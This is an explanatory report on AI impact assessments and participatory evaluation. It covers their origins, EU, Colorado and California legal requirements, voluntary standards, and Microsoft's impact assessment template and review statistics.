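# AI impact assessments and community participation in AI evaluation: how common they are and whether they work

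## What impact assessments and participatory evaluation are, and how to tell whether they work

An AI impact assessment is a structured, written examination of whom an AI system may affect, how, and what the organisation responsible will do about it. Participatory evaluation is testing in which people from outside the developer (the organisation that builds the model or system) help decide what to test, do the testing or judge the results. People often describe both as routine for AI developers. A company can do either without the other, for example by writing an impact assessment without consulting any outsiders, so evidence that one is common or effective is not evidence about the other.

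### Origins

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and report the findings in an Environmental Impact Statement. Similar assessments followed for privacy, data protection and human rights.

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to software in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Their proposal, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, covered "automated decision systems" in public agencies, such as tools that score a defendant's risk of reoffending or rate teachers. An agency would assess its existing and planned systems, let outside researchers examine them, tell the public about them before buying them, and take comments. It would also give people a way to challenge a poor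 assessment or a harmful use, in court if necessary. Reisman and colleagues warned that without oversight, an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget".

Corporate impact assessments are often less extensive. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments – What Impact Do They Have?*, Kozlowska (2021), writing as a sociologist on an ethics team at Microsoft, describes the corporate version as a document that a product team fills in, maybe with help from ethics specialists. It keeps the self-assessment from AI Now's version but omits the public notice, the comments, the outside researchers and the right to challenge.

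Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces. *Designing Democracy*, a history of a later project in the same tradition, recounts how the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union in the early 1970s on a project about planning and control. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn ties this work to "the idea of industrial democracy". The aim was to give workers a say over the machines that would be used to organise their work.

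The "evaluation" half of the name comes from the assessment of aid projects and social programmes, where "participatory evaluation" was already a loose term. Cullen and Coryn (2011) object that a standard definition covers both people who collect and analyse the data and people who only have a say in choosing the questions. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects using a much narrower definition, which includes a project only if public documents show some mechanism by which affected people or front-line staff can influence decisions. This excludes ordinary user testing. A wide definition is more useful for finding out how much outside testing goes on, but it doesn't show who the outsiders are or how much say they have.

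### Who the participants are

Discussions of "diverse participation" often merge three groups: paid raters and end users, outside experts, and affected communities. Paid raters and end users give feedback on the developer's terms, by scoring outputs against instructions somebody else wrote or by trying a product and reporting what annoys them. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call the unpaid and underpaid labour behind AI "participation as work", and want developers to recognise and pay for it as work. Outside experts contribute specialist knowledge, as when a developer hires a chemist for red teaming (trying to make an AI system behave badly to find its faults). An affected community is a group that bears a system's effects, whether or not its members use the system. For example, a hiring tool affects the job applicants it rejects,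 although its users are employers.

A rater pool can be demographically diverse and still give no community a say in the evaluation. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (2025) argues for community testing partly on the basis that speech recognition systems were found to perform significantly worse on Black speakers. Researchers can discover such a gap using recordings of Black speakers, without involving any of them in choosing the test or judging the result.

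In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), members of a community, such as residents of Kerala in southern India, help write the criteria for judging AI images of their material culture. An outside expert could check whether images of an object are accurate. But several may be accurate, and the community may still care which of them the world sees, a preference the expert could not supply.

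### Arnstein's ladder

How much say participants have is a separate matter from who they are, and the usual scale for it comes from Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The scale ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the final plan. Arnstein drew on US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, and had been a chief adviser on one of them.

| Band | Rungs, from the bottom up | What citizens can do |
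| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Attend, while officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Hear, speak or advise, while officials keep the decision |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Bargain over the decision, or take it |

One of her examples of consultation is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials held a show of hands on each part of a plan that residents had not helped to draw up. An observer compared asking who was in favour of a health clinic to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, though, consultation changed the plan. Planners had assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.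 The ladder measures power rather than results, and people on a low rung sometimes get what they need even though they have no way to insist on it.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) developed a shorter scale for AI (consult, include, collaborate, own) and applied it to 80 research papers that reported participatory methods. Most of the projects fell under "consult." Participants could influence the type of model, its features, its objectives or its decision thresholds in only 8 of the 80, and they could not rule out using AI in any of the 80. These were design projects that researchers chose to write up, so the figures are at best a rough guide to product testing inside companies. Still, companies with a nearly finished product probably don't give participants more influence.

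Sloane and colleagues use "participation-washing" for the worst form of participation, in which an organisation consults people but their input cannot affect the result. It is a form of ethics-washing, the charge that companies adopt the appearance of ethical practice to win trust or avoid regulation without changing how they make decisions.

### What convergence would mean

To say that developers have converged on a practice is to say four things at once:

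- most of them do it;
- their versions are alike;
- they do it routinely, and not just once for a flagship product;
- the result binds decisions, so that a bad finding can delay, change or stop a release.

One of these can easily be true without the others. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, states that every major AI lab now conducts some form of public consultation. Even if that is true, it shows only how common consultation is. "Some form" could mean an online survey at one lab and a standing panel at another. The essay distinguishes gathering input for other people's decisions from binding power over how a system operates, and criticizes policy frameworks for often conflating the two. A practice that is easy to adopt and commits nobody to anything is likely to spread fast, so wide adoption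 is weak evidence for the other three.

### From the practice to less harm

If developers converged on the same practice, that would not show that it helps either, since they could all be doing the same useless thing. A practice is effective if someone carries it out, it turns up a problem, the finding reaches a person with authority, the system or its release changes as a result, and this reduces harm.

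In an invented example, a developer sells a tool that scores recorded job interviews, and a supermarket chain is about to start using it. The chain would then be a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Nobody at the developer knows that the tool marks applicants down for long pauses, and so marks down people who stammer.

Impact assessments and participatory evaluation may be carried out in name only. For example, a product manager might fill in the assessment after the sale has gone through, copying answers from the last product's assessment, and the "outside" testers might be employees from another department.

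Suppose instead that both exercises are done properly and on time. The assessment can still miss the fault, because its template covers sex, race and age, for which the company has data, but not speech. A bias audit, which measures whether a system's results differ between demographic groups, would miss it for the same reason. The test panel will probably find it only if a member stammers and gets to see the scores.

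If one tester does notice the problem, she might tell the researcher running the session, who then writes a forty-page summary. The head of product, who decides on the release, might receive one line about "accessibility feedback".

The head of product might also read all forty pages and release on schedule anyway, with a note in the manual suggesting that employers offer an alternative. Or engineers might fix the fault, and an update might bring it back six months later. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that participatory findings often end up as qualitative reports rather than tests that developers can rerun on later versions, which makes a returning fault easy to miss.

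Finally, changing the tool may not reduce the harm. Once pauses no longer count, the score may depend more on speaking speed, which penalises the same applicants. The supermarket chain may switch to a rival product with the same fault. And if the chain hires more people who stammer the following year, the reason may be a labour shortage.

If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold and harm would decrease in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

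The chain can understate the benefit of an assessment, because engineers who know one is coming may avoid a fault that would otherwise have been recorded as a finding. Reisman and colleagues point to a similar effect in environmental assessment, which has not solved environmental degradation but has a reputation for making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values. This kind of benefit is hard to measure.

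### Impacts as proxies for harm

Even a diligent assessment measures harm only indirectly. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that the "impacts" in these documents are only proxies for harm. A harm happens to people, such as an illness or a lost job, whereas an impact is something organisations have agreed to measure, usually as a difference from what would have happened without the project. For example, an environmental assessment estimates the pollutants in a river, but does not measure the resulting disease or inedible crops. Kozlowska gives an AI example, a face recognition system whose accuracy must not differ by more than 10% between groups. Even if the system meets that benchmark, its makers will still know nothing about how repeated misrecognition affects a person.

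Part of the explanation is that organisations need numbers they can compare, so they favour harms that already have a metric. Metcalf and colleagues also describe a circular problem they call the assessor's regress, in which people need to know what the harms are to tell whether an assessment has caught them, but need an assessment to find out. As a solution, they propose a forum that can question the assessment and order changes, drawing on several kinds of expertise, including that of affected communities. A company that assesses itself and then chooses which findings to act on is acting as its own forum.

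One of Metcalf and colleagues' two main cases is a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar. It listed impacts on rights such as security, for example that accounts inciting violence "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not describe the harm to people in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. Yet they report that Facebook then removed pages and accounts linked to the Myanmar military, under pressure from both the public and the assessment. The assessment therefore seems to have helped bring about a change, even though it was written after the event and relied on distant proxies for harm.

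The other case is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether someone would refer a child again and whether the child would go into foster care. The tool used these outcomes as proxies for abuse, but they record what neighbours and agencies do. In a related criticism, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that the county's 2024 evaluation, which measured accuracy and racial disparities, could not address whether treating poverty as a sign of risk is itself harmful.

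Neither case quite fits the argument. The Myanmar report did not assess an algorithm, and the Allegheny tool, as Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge, had gone through several audits but no algorithmic impact assessment. Every measurement is also a proxy, and a crude one can still catch a serious fault. But the argument holds for the last step, because a better number in an assessment is only evidence about the system, and evidence about harm has to come from the people it affects.

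### What each kind of evidence can reach

| Evidence | Links it can reach | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laws and standards | None directly; they set out what organisations should do | Organisations may not comply |
| Company documents | Practice carried out, problem found, sometimes a change | The company chooses what to publish |
| Surveys and interviews | Practice carried out, finding reaches someone with authority, changes that staff remember | Staff describe their own work, and seldom see the harm |
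| Experiments | Problem found | Participants usually have no real release to decide on |
| Compliance records | Practice carried out, across many organisations | A filed form may be a poor one |
| Case reports | Any link, including harm | It is hard to know what would have happened otherwise |

Much of the research on companies falls in the third row. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in industry. The studies used interviews, surveys, workshops, ethnographies and other methods. Such studies are good at showing why a finding never reaches the head of product, but poorly suited to showing whether an applicant was better off.

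Outcome evidence shows that a practice changed a system, a release decision or the harm people suffered, and not only the paperwork. It requires some kind of comparison. Metcalf and colleagues describe one from a neighbouring practice, auditing by outside researchers. Gender Shades, a published audit, showed that commercial face recognition systems did worst on darker-skinned women. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini compared the audited companies' systems with others that the audit had not covered, and found significantly less bias in the audited ones. That is good evidence that public audits change systems, but an outside audit is neither an impact assessment nor participatory evaluation, and an error rate is still a proxy. For the invented hiring tool, reaching the last link would mean tracking how many applicants who stammer get jobs before and after the fix, both at employers that use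 the tool and at similar employers that do not.

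## What laws and standards require

The best-known legal duty to write an AI impact assessment is in Article 27 of the EU AI Act (2024). It applies to some deployers, not to developers as such, starting in December 2027. In the United States, Colorado passed a wider duty but repealed it before it took effect, while California has had rules in force since January 2026. Some voluntary standards also call for impact assessments, and they cover developers directly.

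### Who must assess under Article 27

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. Before using one of these systems for the first time, certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The European Commission's *Article 27* page, which reproduces the legal text, shows that the duty covers:

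- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services, for example in healthcare, education or social housing;
- anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, are exempt.

Most private companies do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A supermarket chain using an AI interview tool would not need one, even though hiring software is high-risk, but a city council using the same tool would. A bank would need one for its lending software but not for its hiring software.

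Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to run a risk management process that covers foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This process overlaps a good deal with an impact assessment, and it is the closest thing to one that the Act requires for the interview tool. *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023), a legal opinion written while the Act was under negotiation, argues that the process cannot replace an assessment by the deployer, because a developer cannot fully assess the risks of a system once it is in use. For example, the developer of the interview tool does not know whether a given employer will reject a candidate with a low score or take a second look.

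Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Neither article requires the developer to involve affected communities.

### What a FRIA must contain

Suppose a city's housing office plans to use a tool that ranks applicants for social housing. Article 27(1) has six items, and the office would have to set out:

- (a) how it will use the tool in its own procedures, such as whether staff see the ranking before they read an application;
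- (b) for how long and how often it will use the tool;
- (c) which categories of people and groups the tool is likely to affect;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the developer has disclosed about the system;
- (e) how staff will oversee the tool;
- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure.

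Items (c) and (d) are the core of the assessment, and they depend on the office knowing its applicants. An office that has never thought about people who share a surname or have no fixed address will probably not list them. The six items do not require the office to test the tool or to show that the benefits justify the risks, although the EU's older data protection impact assessment does require a judgement about necessity and proportionality. Item (f) covers only what happens once a risk has materialised.

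The office must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and send it the completed template. The office does not need to wait for approval. Under separate registration rules, public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed duties. Article 27 is not on that list, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA will depend largely on national law.

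The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the developer's existing assessment, and the deployer decides whether any changes require an update. This gives developers a commercial reason to write assessments that their customers can reuse, which may be the main way Article 27 affects them. A reused assessment could be better than one written by a small housing office with no technical staff. But the developer can't describe the office's applicants or its complaints procedure, so an assessment written to fit every customer will be weakest on these items, which matter most.

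### How consultation became optional

The European Commission's original proposal for the Act contained no FRIA. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) traces the idea to human rights impact assessment and credits the European Parliament with getting it into the law. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Parliament's version of the duty, then numbered Article 29a, was much more demanding than the one in the final Act. Lawrence-Archer reprints Parliament's version in full.

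| Point | Parliament's draft, June 2023 | Final Article 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployers covered | All deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
| Affected people | Deployers, except small and medium-sized firms, involve their representatives "to best extent possible" and give bodies six weeks to respond | No duty |
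| Risks without a plan to mitigate them | Deployer may not use the system | No equivalent rule |
| Content | Also covers the environment, marginalised groups and compliance with fundamental rights law | The six items above |

A binding consultation requirement was dropped during the negotiations, and the final Act has a sentence in its preamble instead. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" "where appropriate" to collect information for the assessment, including representatives of groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own. Recital 65 similarly suggests that developers involve experts and external stakeholders "when relevant" in choosing risk management measures.

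Affected people lost only an indirect and limited role. The draft named equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners (unions and employers' organisations) and data protection agencies as examples of who should be involved. These institutions represent people, and the deployer only had to receive their input. Arnstein's ladder classes this as consultation, a form of tokenism. Still, an equality body with six weeks to read the housing office's plans might have asked about applicants with no fixed address, and could have complained publicly if the office ignored it.

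The rule against using a system without a mitigation plan may have been the greater loss, because it was the only part of the draft that made a decision depend on the assessment's findings. But the deployer would have both written the plan and judged whether it was detailed enough, which weakened the rule.

The final Act is weaker on this point than the EU's older data protection law. Article 35(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". This is still a duty, although the qualifier gives organisations a lot of discretion.

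National governments might restore some of the requirements dropped from the AI Act. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, so member states may impose stricter requirements on their own authorities. The Act's duties on developers are fully harmonised, so states cannot add to them. If this reading is right, a country could require its housing offices to consult tenants about an AI tool, but could not require the tool's developer to do so.

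### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The law's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

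Those reasons apply more to developers' obligations than to FRIAs. A developer may need a technical standard to know how accurate a system has to be, but a housing office can write down whom its tool affects without one. The office does need a template to fill in and an authority to send the form to, and in the summer of 2026 there was no template.

The delay also exempts more older systems, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A bank could therefore keep using a 2026 credit-scoring system for years without writing a FRIA for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of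 digital rights groups and its partners, criticizes the exemption for giving developers an incentive to release products before the deadline.

The Omnibus also changed how a FRIA relates to a data protection impact assessment. Originally, the FRIA was to "complement" the data protection assessment. Under the new text, if the data protection assessment already meets a FRIA obligation, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the FRIA. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, counts this among the law's "greater allowances".

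EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the FRIA, which industry had pressed legislators to remove or replace, and accepted that cross-references can avoid duplicated work. It worries, however, that deployers will point to the data protection document and skip the rest. The two assessments cover different risks. In one of Lawrence-Archer's hypothetical examples, a border agency uses AI to predict where unseaworthy migrant boats will appear and to decide where to send patrols. The system uses only data about the routes of earlier boats. Because it processes no personal data, the agency needs no data protection assessment, yet a wrong prediction could leave people to drown.

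As written, the new wording does not permit the shortcut EDRi fears, because it covers only obligations the deployer has "already met". Whether deployers take the shortcut anyway will depend on how closely regulators read the forms they receive.

### The draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft follows Article 27(1) item by item, with questions to guide deployers. An accompanying notice explains who needs a FRIA and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and plans to turn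 the final version into an online tool.

The questionnaire follows Article 27(1), whose list does not include consultation. Recital 96 says deployers "could" involve affected people, and the questionnaire can prompt them to consider this but cannot require it. A prompt might still encourage consultation, because it is mildly embarrassing to send a regulator a form with "whom did you consult?" left blank. An official who wants to hold meetings with tenants could also use the question to justify the cost.

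ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for more. It called stakeholder engagement essential to performing a FRIA and urged the Commission to consult the public on the template. The Commission has now held that consultation, which gives outsiders some say over the questions but not over any particular system. Experts also still treat participation as part of the method. For example, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an unofficial advice note for EU-funded researchers, includes a section on its role.

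### Colorado's repealed duty

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered a wider range of companies than Article 27. It applied to AI systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, healthcare, legal services or essential government services, so it would have covered the supermarket chain with its interview tool.

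Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose and context;
- known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against them;
- the data going in and the outputs coming out;
- measures of performance and known limitations;
- transparency and monitoring after deployment.

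Developers did not have to write this assessment, but they had to give deployers the documentation needed to complete it. Developers also had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt. The state's attorney general could demand to see an assessment, but the public could not. The act did not require anyone to consult affected people.

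These requirements never took effect. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then repealed the impact assessments in May 2026 through Senate Bill 26-189.

The arguments for repealing the Colorado act date back to its signing. In his signing statement, Polis wrote that he thought its compliance regime was too complex, feared it would hold back innovation in the state, and would have preferred a single federal approach. He also objected that the act regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent, whereas he thought discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. Business groups raised similar concerns about cost, especially for companies that buy a tool and cannot see how it works. In December 2025, an executive order by President Trump singled out the act on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results.

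Defenders of the 2024 act, including consumer and labour groups, argued that people often do not know that software helped decide against them, and so cannot challenge the decision. This seems to be the strongest reason for assessments in particular. An applicant who stammers can find out, at best, that she was rejected. Only the employer or the developer can see whether the tool rejects people who stammer more often than other applicants. Rights to notice or appeal help her with her own case, but do not require anyone to look for such a pattern.

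The objection about cost also has some merit, because assessing every such system annually is a burden. Nobody ever had to file an assessment in Colorado, so there is no record of what the assessments would have cost or what problems they would have found.

### California's risk assessments

California instead uses privacy law. Regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency, in force since 1 January 2026, require larger businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal information. These include selling it, processing sensitive data, and using automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as work, housing, loans, education or healthcare. The agency removed the term "artificial intelligence" from the rules during drafting, so the duty depends on how a business uses personal information, whether or not its software counts as AI.

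These rules also apply to some developers. A business must assess the risks of processing personal information that it intends to use to train automated technology for significant decisions or systems that recognise faces or emotions. In California, the developer of the interview tool would probably need a risk assessment if it trained the tool on recordings of real applicants. The supermarket chain would probably need one if the tool effectively replaced a human decision. The training rule would not apply to a company that trained a tool only on data that isn't about identifiable people.

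The business must finish the assessment before starting a new activity. For activities already under way, it has until 31 December 2027. It must review each assessment at least every three years, and sooner if there is a material change. From April 2028 it must send the agency summary information about its assessments, and the agency or the attorney general can ask for the full reports.

The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the activity if the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits, which is closer to a release decision than anything in Article 27. But the business itself weighs the risks against the benefits. It must involve the employees who take part in the processing, and it "may" involve outsiders, such as experts on bias or the consumers whose data it uses.

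### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the two main international standards bodies, sets out how organisations that develop or deploy AI should manage it. To conform, an organisation must define a process for assessing the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and societies. It must carry out assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed, and keep the results. The organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. A certificate shows that the process exists and that staff follow it, but gives little evidence of how good any particular assessment was.

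ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is a guide to doing an impact assessment. It covers when to assess, who should be responsible, which uses are sensitive enough to need closer attention, and how to record, approve and review the results. The written assessment should describe the system, its data and model, the setting in which people will use it, the parties it affects, and its likely benefits and harms, including those from failure and misuse. This list is fuller than the one in Article 27, but the standard is only guidance, so organisations can choose which parts to follow.

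The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is also voluntary, and free. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation estimates the likelihood and size of a system's impacts on people and communities. Under "manage", it decides whether to go ahead with developing or deploying the system.

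NIST's framework is the most explicit of these texts about involving outsiders. NIST asks organisations to collect feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, and to let end users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. It also asks them to consult affected communities during assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that is comfortable with a risk can decide not to consult the people who bear it.

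Voluntary standards can acquire some legal weight. Colorado's 2024 act would have given a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and a Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a similar defence based on NIST's work. The EU has a more formal mechanism. Its law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows "harmonised" European standards, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring this presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies writing the harmonised standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, had appeared by October 2026.

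### Is the law converging?

| Instrument | Who is bound | Assessment | Participation | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | FRIA before first use | Optional (Recital 96) | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems | Risk management process | Optional (Recital 65) | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
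| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations whose use of personal data is high-risk | Data protection impact assessment | Seek people's views "where appropriate" | In force |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Deployers | Annual impact assessment | None required | Repealed before taking effect |
| California privacy regulations | Larger businesses, including some developers | Risk assessment before a new activity | Optional for outsiders | In force; existing activities due by end of 2027 |
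| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless they choose | Regular impact assessments | No fixed duty to consult affected people | Available; certification possible |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | Guidance on impact assessment | Identify affected parties | Available |
| NIST framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Estimate impacts, decide whether to proceed | Consult "as necessary" | Available |

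The assessments are becoming fairly similar in content. Under nearly all of these texts, an assessment covers what a system is for, whom it may affect, how it could harm them and what the organisation will do about it. A multinational company could write one core document and adapt it to each text.

The requirements differ much more on who must write the assessment. Article 27 and the Colorado act put the main duty on deployers, California's rules also cover some developers, and only the voluntary standards include an impact assessment for developers in general. Mandatory schemes already in operation, such as New York City's Local Law 144, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the rules for US federal agencies, cover either a single use or the government's own systems. A developer that writes an impact assessment for every product in 2026 is mostly doing so by choice or because its customers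 want one.

In 2026 California's binding assessment rules came into force, the EU postponed its assessment duty by 16 months, and Colorado abandoned its own. None of the three laws has an automatic consequence for a bad finding, so an organisation can record a serious risk, complete the form and go ahead, unless another law forbids the harm itself.

The laws and standards are more alike on participation, because almost all of them let the organisation decide whether to consult anyone. The GDPR comes closest to requiring consultation, but only "where appropriate", and the organisation is the first to judge when that is.

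## How AI developers carry out impact assessments

The law mostly lets developers decide whether to write an impact assessment, so the best evidence of how they do it is what they publish. Microsoft has released a blank form, a guide to completing it and yearly figures on its reviews. Other large developers publish less about the social effects of their products, although they all now issue separate documents about catastrophic risks.

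### Microsoft's template

Microsoft (2022) released its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template in June 2022. The company's internal rules at the time, the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, required teams to complete an assessment for every AI system. Teams did this early, typically while still working out what the product would be.

The product team fills in the form itself. In an accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) advises teams to hold group sessions with colleagues who have different expertise. The guide includes a worked example about a fictional system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital.

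The first part is a profile of the system. The team names the authors and reviewers, gives planned release dates, and describes in plain language what the system does, where customers will use it and which languages it supports. It then lists the intended uses, including who will use the system, for what and where. With the hospital system, staff use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators use them to schedule nurses' shifts. Insurers might also use the predictions to refuse to pay for longer stays. The team records this as an "unsupported use" because it has not designed or tested the system for that.

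The team repeats the second part for each intended use. It explains how the system solves the problem, then fills in a table of stakeholders with the benefits and harms for each. The guide has prompts for ten kinds of stakeholder, including users, people the system makes predictions about, hackers, bystanders and communities. In the hospital example, the team lists emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled surgery, because the model often lacks an emergency patient's medical history and may predict less accurately for them. The team leaves out the past patients whose records trained the model, reasoning that their data is anonymous and the finished system cannot affect them.

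Next, the team assesses fairness by asking whether the system could work worse for some demographic groups, give them fewer resources or opportunities, or stereotype them. The team chooses which groups to prioritise. The guide mentions children, elderly people and religious minorities, among others, but it can't list everyone. An assessment of the hypothetical interview tool would mention people who stammer only if someone involved thought of them.

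The third part covers limitations, failures and misuse. One prompt in the guide is to imagine a very negative news story about the system. The fourth part covers whether the training data suits the places where customers will use the system and the people there.

In the last part, the team lists all the harms in one table, with a mitigation for each. For example, patients on low incomes may have a history of short stays because they could not afford longer ones. The model might therefore predict short stays for them even when they are very ill, so they could miss out on a bed. The team plans to check the data and the system's performance for this group, and to reconsider the design if the predictions or the allocation of beds differ for them.

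This problem is worth identifying, but whether the team detects it depends largely on which check it runs. If poorer patients keep going home early, the predictions of short stays will be accurate, and comparing error rates won't reveal a problem. The team would have to compare the predictions themselves, or which patients get beds.

Finally, the reviewers sign the form. At a minimum, the product manager verifies that it is complete, and each division decides who else must approve it before development begins. Reviewers confirm that the document drew on different expertise "within the team", but they do not have to confirm that anyone spoke to the people in the stakeholder table. Under the guide, teams can use focus groups and surveys as evidence that a system suits its purpose, but they can also use marketing reports. The team must update the form at least once a year, when it adds an intended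 use, and before each new release stage.

### What triggers a deeper review

The form has no score, and no level of harm at which a team must stop. Instead, some answers send the system to a central group, the Office of Responsible AI. A team must report a "Sensitive Use" if the use or misuse of its system could:

- affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work, housing or healthcare;
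- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- threaten human rights.

The interview tool would qualify on the first ground. In the hospital example, the team decides that every use it has thought of is sensitive, including unintended ones. It must then follow the central group's guidance on reducing the harms, so it no longer decides alone. There is also a list of "Restricted Uses", which have specific limits on their development or deployment.

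Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so its teams may now use different forms. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes separate chapters for AI that the company develops and AI from other firms that it deploys. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version.

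### How many reviews, and what they changed

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The Sensitive Use team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so about a quarter arrived in the latest year. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

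Review before release looks routine at Microsoft, and it also seems to cover the company's most important models. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the reviewed releases included every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of its own Phi models.

It is much harder to find out what the reviews achieve. The 2026 report's account of them gives no number for products that reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for changes. It offers case studies instead:

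- Testers of an image generator, MAI-Image-1, found that a request for something like people on a trampoline could produce pictures of children whom the user had not asked for. The team made the safety filter stricter, and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.
- Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, had a Sensitive Use review. It needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything, and it refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees.
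- In the Sensitive Use review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, one worry was that users leave out important details. Someone with calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions.

These product changes are better evidence than a count of forms. But Microsoft chose the examples, and all three products were released. Testing revealed the fault in the image generator, and the case study does not mention a written assessment. Microsoft might have added some of the safeguards anyway, since few customers would want an agent that emails their colleagues without permission.

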